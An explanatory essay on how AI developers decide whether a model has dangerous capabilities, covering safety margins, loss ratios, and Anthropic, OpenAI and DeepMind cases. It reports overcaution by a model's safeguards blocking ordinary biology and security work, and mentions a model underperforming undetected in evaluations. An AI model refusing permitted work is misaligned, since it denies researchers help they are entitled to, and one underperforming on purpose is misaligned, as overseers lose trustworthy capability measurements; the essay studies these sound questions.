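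Outsiders can't easily resolve the dispute. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI development, but without the evidence the public has to trust either Anthropic's judgment or METR's. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

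### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. In June 2025, the company announced that its models were approaching High in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having reached that level. It said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

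OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025, it began planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. It later judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was at High but not Critical.

A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also at that level if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

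On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgment and tests run over the previous few days. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations.

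OpenAI therefore added safeguards without waiting for proof. This was especially sensible because a Critical model can endanger its developer and anyone whose systems it can reach, even before release. Waiting a month for a firmer conclusion would have left the model under weaker controls when OpenAI knew least about it.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that the model could take over a computer through a well-protected browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating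 system.

This evidence is much easier to interpret than Anthropic's evidence on novel weapons, because a working attack proves that the model can carry it out. Astra's ability to underperform without detection, described earlier, would have undermined a finding that the capability was absent, but it does not weaken a finding that it is present. The finding still requires judgment, because the definition requires attacks on "many" systems and OpenAI described only a few. But if OpenAI was wrong, the error was a false positive, which is probably the less harmful kind.

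OpenAI released Astra on September 3 despite the finding that the dangerous capability was present, because it had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Like a finding that a capability is absent, that conclusion depends on a failure to find something, in this case a reliable way around the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to stop the requests that Astra does not refuse.

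In December, the UK AI Security Institute said its own results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had turned the safeguards off, no defenders were responding to the attacks, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than it intended. The mistake is the main reason for caution, because more successes with the same extra access would not show how the models would do without it. Even so, a separate organization reached the same conclusion with a different test.

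### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind handled a similar problem in 2025 by defining two kinds of level in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model at a critical capability level could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. A model that reaches a lower alert threshold might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

The company found in testing that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. Of the five verdicts, the result was a finding of absence with a warning.

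The two levels let the company respond to a worrying result without claiming more than it knew. Anthropic did something similar when it added safeguards to Mythos 5.1, but it had not set a lower level in advance to require them. But an alert threshold works only if it is far enough below the critical level. OpenAI's hacking scores jumped within three months, as described earlier, which suggests that a small gap might give no warning.

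### Burdens of proof and safety margins

The companies' written rules differ in what has to be shown before stronger safeguards apply.

| Rule | What triggers a response | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2 | Anthropic cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Required, but with no general figure |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI research, 2026 | Anthropic determines that its models could replace its researchers, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress | The threshold is meant as an early warning |
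| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | The model can do what the definition describes; with Astra, OpenAI acted when it could not rule this out | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The model reaches an alert threshold | The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level |

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy was the clearest about the burden of proof, because it did not let the company use weak or ambiguous tests to avoid stronger safeguards. When a rule applies only if the company "determines" that a model has crossed a threshold, poor tests make the rule less likely to apply. Companies have not always used this leeway. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify how sure the company has to be, but OpenAI acted on Astra while it was still unsure.

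The European Union has gone some way toward a common standard. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Before they decide that a severe risk is acceptable, signatories have to include a safety margin suited to that risk. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

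- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because evaluators did not elicit the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate
- the safeguards may fail, or people may find ways around them

The Code also requires evaluators to try to prevent both weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model, through methods such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing power. Their elicitation should at least match what people who want to misuse the model could realistically achieve.

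Better elicitation gives a developer a more accurate estimate of what a model can do, while a margin of this kind protects against the remaining error. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, and no single figure would suit every risk. A developer could base it on past errors. If improved elicitation has typically raised a model's score by 15 points after the first assessment, the developer could apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores within 15 points of the threshold, or use a larger margin if some past gaps were much wider.

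The ratings of Mythos 5.1 show how much a margin for error can matter. If only a 4 counts as reaching CB-2, none of the experts' scores came close to triggering the verdict by itself. If Anthropic had assumed that its testers might underestimate the model by one point and set the trigger at 3, the scores from the two chemists who found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist would have reached it. Anthropic's own rule would then have required the stronger safeguards that the company instead chose to apply.

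## The case for conservative thresholds and its costs

A developer that adds a safety margin will apply strong safeguards to some models that don't need them, just as a hospital with a strict standard for brain death will keep some dead patients on ventilators. People who think these costs are worth paying usually rely on some or all of five claims:

- a false negative does far more harm than a false positive
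- a false negative is harder to undo
- tests tend to understate what a model or a brain can do
- the people a false negative would harm have not consented to the risk
- even rare mistakes would destroy public trust

The loss ratio rises as the potential harm becomes greater and harder to reverse. If tests understate ability, a model with a clean result is more likely to have the capability than it seems. Consent and trust are reasons to set a stricter threshold than expected costs alone would require.

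### How well the claims hold up

Few people doubt that an AI-assisted epidemic would be far worse than a delayed product, but it is harder to show how likely one is. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. In September 2026, the company described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) adds that the latest models have stronger safeguards against such research. The five cases show that people do make risky requests, but not how much harm would have followed if Claude had answered them.

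Exaggerating the loss ratio also does harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines the effects of a regulator greatly overestimating the probability or severity of a catastrophe. If the true loss ratio is 10 and the regulator uses 1,000, it will restrict any model with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, when it should tolerate a chance of up to 9 percent.

Wrongly declaring a patient brain-dead can kill them, while a needless delay usually does them no harm. This claim is less certain if the people waiting for organs also count, for the reasons given earlier.

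A false negative is usually harder to undo than a false positive, but some losses from caution are permanent too. For example, if holding back a better model delays the discovery of a drug, some patients may die waiting for it.

The evidence that tests understate ability is strongest in AI. Kang and colleagues roughly doubled one model's hacking score without retraining it. Brain-death examinations also tend to understate function, because most confounders hide it. Nobody knows how large the typical error is in either field.

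Lack of consent is a limited reason for caution, because patients who would benefit from faster research never agreed to wait for it, just as strangers who might die in an attack never agreed to that risk. Many people think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than withholding a benefit, which would favor caution. Without that view, lack of consent is mainly a reason to let a public body set the standard, whatever standard it chooses.

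There is little direct evidence about trust. Wrong declarations of brain death would plausibly damage trust, but delay may too. In New York, fewer families consented to donation when the examinations were further apart. Excessive caution can also make a developer look foolish. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's blocking of biology questions became a running joke. Users who think a safeguard is arbitrary may be more willing to look for ways around it.

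### What caution costs in hospitals

Until doctors finish testing for brain death, a family doesn't know whether their relative is alive, and the patient occupies an intensive-care bed. *Analysis of brain death declaration process and its impact on organ donation* (Paixão, Nascimento and colleagues, 2020) reports a median of 20.75 hours from the first examination to the last test for 159 patients at a Brazilian trauma center.

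The researchers found no significant effect of delay on donation. Of the 150 patients in one comparison, 53 became donors, the families of 75 refused, and only 6 were lost as donors because their hearts stopped. When the ancillary test came within 2.5 hours of the second examination, 41 percent of patients became donors, compared with 31 percent when it took more than 15 hours. These two groups included only 68 patients, so the true donation rate after a long wait could plausibly be anywhere from 33 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than after a short one. The study is too small to show that delay is harmless. Paixão and colleagues also cite other studies that link slow declarations to more cardiac arrests, higher intensive-care costs and organs in poorer condition.

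Patients spent a median of 86.6 hours in intensive care before their first examination. Some of that time was probably necessary, but the researchers blame the slow process on a shortage of neurologists and neurosurgeons, poor training and limited access to ancillary tests. The hospital could therefore have spared families many hours of waiting without accepting weaker evidence of death.

A strict standard also doesn't commit anyone to indefinite life support. The two-year-old boy who breathed after being declared dead was legally alive when his parents chose to end support because of his poor prognosis. Some patients who don't meet the criteria for brain death can still donate organs after their hearts stop. Both options reduce the harm from refusing to declare brain death when the evidence is doubtful.

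### Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, sent each blocked query to a weaker model, first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Anthropic expected many false positives but said it accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic." It had found in testing that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help unavailable elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial requests are also hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A weapons developer can disguise a request as research of this kind.

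Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but it estimated that this would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. The broad block let programmers and other users have the model immediately, but made it less useful to people with questions about biology. Constantin writes that some users reported harmless requests stopping their sessions in the middle of a task.

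In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. People could usually get answers about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. It also blocks some requests close to the boundary that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic describes as a safety margin.

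The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. An outsider would need the miss rates from before and after the change to judge whether it made the safeguard less burdensome or less protective.

If malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an excellent classifier blocks will be harmless. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives the general rule for tools that predict violent crime. If 1 percent of people will commit a violent offense, the tool has to be 99 times as likely to flag one of them as to flag anyone else for half of its flags to be correct. If one biology query in 10,000 were malicious, a classifier would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to flag a malicious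 query as a harmless one to reach the same accuracy. Blocking thousands of harmless queries to stop one dangerous request can still be worthwhile, because most of those users only get a good answer instead of a better one.

Professional researchers lose more. Later in August, Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, but its *Expanding support for scientists* explains that those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its weaker Opus models. The company was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to stronger models, and had begun enrolling them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and does not recommend even Fable 5.2 for professional biology or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges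 that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for beneficial research, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

Defenders of computer networks face similar obstacles, because they often have to attack a system to find its flaws. Anthropic says that Fable models can help with routine security tasks but that users should expect frequent fallbacks. Defenders with a legitimate need can apply for fewer restrictions, but only on the weaker Opus models. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious health answers from AI models are themselves dangerous.

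Broad safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent evaluators used Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards blocked. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who didn't check the logs would have scored the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's. A safeguard meant to limit the harm of a false negative could therefore produce a false negative, unless trusted evaluators can test the model without it.

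### Changing the safeguard without changing the verdict

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards but did not withdraw its finding that Fable 5 could help people make weapons. Users had complained, correctly, that the classifier blocked harmless questions, but their complaints were not evidence that the model itself was safe.

A company can also keep a safeguard after changing its verdict. If later tests made Anthropic more confident that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for novel weapons, it might still keep the model's extra protections because some doubt remained.

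A more precise safeguard justifies more caution, because it does less harm when it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a missed capability would do 20 times as much harm as needlessly applying a broad safeguard. The developer should then go without the safeguard only if the probability that the capability is present is at most 4.8 percent. If a better classifier reduces the harm to innocent users by 85 percent without missing more dangerous requests, the ratio rises from 20 to about 133, and the tolerable probability falls to about 0.75 percent. The developer should therefore apply the safeguard to more models than before.

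### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts that governments needn't wait for certainty and that even a small chance of disaster can justify spending money. He objects to stronger versions, which require regulation whenever an activity might be harmful and make the activity's supporters prove that it is safe. Because regulation and inaction also create risks, a strong principle forbids them too, and so, in his words, it "leads in no direction at all."

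Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they often ignore the side effects of regulation. With AI, people would know about the victims of an engineered epidemic but couldn't identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year sooner.

His objection defeats a rule that forbids any release that might contribute to a catastrophe, because withholding the model might also contribute to one. The loss-ratio rule is not open to this objection, because it counts the losses from both errors and can favor release.

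The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to repair the precautionary principle. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that his version has to specify a kind of harm, what evidence is needed that an activity could cause it, and a precaution. It must also be consistent, so the same rule can't recommend against the precaution, and efficient, so it favors cheaper precautions.

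Suppose a rule requires developers to block anything that might contribute to an epidemic. Blocking vaccine research might itself contribute to one, so the rule would forbid a block that it also requires. A rule that requires blocking only when there is evidence of significant help to weapon makers avoids this problem, unless equally good evidence shows that the block would cause an epidemic. Steel's efficiency requirement would also favor Anthropic's August classifier over the original, if the two protect equally well.

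The reviewer worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times. Cautious scientists would write a cautious report, and regulators would then apply an already cautious rule to it. AI developers could make this mistake too. Suppose an evaluator doubles the estimated probability of danger three times, to allow for weak elicitation, doubtful scores and future improvements, although the original estimate already included all three. The final figure is eight times too high. If the company then applies a loss ratio of 100, it behaves as though the ratio were about 800. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and its uncertainty, and leaving the extra caution to whoever makes the decision.

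Sunstein later defended two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The first is that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Hosting a model rather than publishing its weights, for example, preserves such an option. The second is that regulators should take special precautions when the worst outcomes are catastrophic, partly because people fail to appreciate how large such losses are.

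### When every model gets the same warning

A developer with a high loss ratio will raise many false alarms. If it applies safeguards to 50 models that each have a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, on average 49 of them will be harmless. Staff and the public may then stop taking the words "cannot rule out" seriously. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* implies a more extreme version of this problem, because no benchmark of practical size can rule out the rarest dangerous behaviors. A company that relied only on benchmarks would therefore have to give every model the same verdict, and readers would learn nothing from it about any particular model.

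Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the probability that a model is dangerous. A model at 2 percent and one at 40 percent may both need safeguards, but readers should worry much more about the second. Developers can also treat "not ruled out" as a temporary finding and plan tests to resolve it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Safeguards introduced too early may also not last. If users put up with a broad block for months and no attack occurs, the developer will face pressure to relax it, perhaps just as its models become more dangerous. Most of this pressure comes from users whose harmless requests are refused, since people who get dangerous help have no reason to complain. A developer can partly guard against this by saying at launch which restrictions are temporary and what evidence would justify removing them. It should also report how many dangerous test requests get through after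 each change. These commitments would make it harder to weaken safeguards unnoticed, though a company that sets its own rules can still change them.

### Sending users to other developers

If one developer blocks a request, the user may take it to another. Suppose 70 percent of the harm that a safeguard would otherwise prevent still happens because attackers switch to an equally capable model with weaker protection. The safeguard burdens innocent users just as much as before, so a loss ratio of 100 falls to 30, and the tolerable probability of danger rises from about 1 percent to about 3 percent.

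This calculation is right for a single company, provided the other model really is as capable. But if every company uses it, each can point to the others as a reason to do less. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that the total danger can then rise unnoticed, as it can with a series of open models.

Shared rules would help, since attackers gain nothing by switching to a developer with the same safeguards. Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked the five worrying cases without being legally required to. Even a law would not reach every developer or recall open models that people have already downloaded. A cautious company can still give defenders some time if its model is well ahead of the others.

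### How large the margin should be

Even people who agree that developers need a safety margin have to choose its size. They could base it on any of these:

| Basis for the margin | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Estimates of both costs and of the probability of danger | The answer can change greatly with uncertain estimates |
| Fixed error limit | A tolerable rate of harm, and a way to connect test results to it | A weak test can meet the limit by clearing very few models |
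| Expert consensus | Independent experts who have learned from relevant cases | They may all share a mistaken assumption |
| Measured under-elicitation | Earlier models tested again with better methods | The next model may have a larger gap |

Manufacturers already use loss ratios to decide how strict their quality checks should be. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) suggests a ratio of at least 20 for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, which means tolerating at most about a 5 percent chance of a bad process. For consumer products, it suggests a ratio that is often between 5 and 10, which means tolerating a 9 to 17 percent chance. A manufacturer can learn from warranty claims and accidents whether it chose well. AI developers have no such record for engineered epidemics, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis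 poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty. One alternative they describe is to look for options that do reasonably well across many possible futures, as planners do for climate and disaster risks.

With a fixed error limit, nobody has to put a value on each outcome for every decision. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

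An AI developer would have to convert such a limit into a maximum acceptable probability that its model has a dangerous capability. Suppose society will accept a one in 10,000 annual chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and a dangerous model would have a 1 percent chance of causing one each year. The developer can then tolerate a 1 percent chance that its model is dangerous. If a dangerous model's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is instead 10 percent, the tolerable chance falls to 0.1 percent. The developer can apply the limit only as precisely as it can estimate what attackers would do with a dangerous model.

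When a test is weak, a strict limit on false approvals can reduce their number without making each approval reliable. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) examined AI systems that judge from video whether a surgeon has a clear enough view of the anatomy to proceed safely. With ordinary settings, one system confirmed the view in 18 of every 100 videos, and 8.3 of those were wrong. Under a guaranteed limit on how often it could approve an inadequate view, it confirmed only 5, of which 2.3 were wrong. The limit prevented most of the false confirmations, but about 46 percent of the remaining ones were still wrong. Similarly, a developer could keep its number of false negatives low by clearing hardly any models, while each finding of absence remained unreliable.

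Medicine set its rules for brain death by expert consensus, which works best when the experts have seen many cases and learned how they turned out. Neurologists have examined many unresponsive patients, but no expert has seen an AI-assisted epidemic. Even neurologists rarely learn of a wrong declaration once support has ended. Ziosi and colleagues say expert judgment may be necessary when historical data are scarce, but that researchers have not studied its limits for advanced AI enough. A panel should at least publish the range of its members' estimates, because an average can hide a serious disagreement.

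Evaluators can check a margin based on under-elicitation more directly, by retesting older models with better methods. If the next model resembles the earlier ones, the chance that its gap will exceed the largest of n earlier gaps is:

1 / (n + 1)

If a developer set its margin at the largest gain found by retesting comparable models, it would need 19 such models to limit the chance of underestimating the next model's gap to 5 percent, and 99 to limit it to 1 percent. Kang and colleagues retested only two models. A margin set at the larger of their two gains would have a one in three chance of being too small for the next model, even if that model were similar.

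McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may have larger gaps. Researchers can measure a gap only against the best method found so far. The margin covers only weak elicitation, not the other uncertainties listed in the EU's Code of Practice.

Measured gaps still seem the best starting point for a safety margin, because each retest can show that the margin was too small. A public body could set the tolerable rate of harm, and experts could estimate what nobody has measured. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, a government agency decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable. AI companies set their own thresholds, often with no safety margin.
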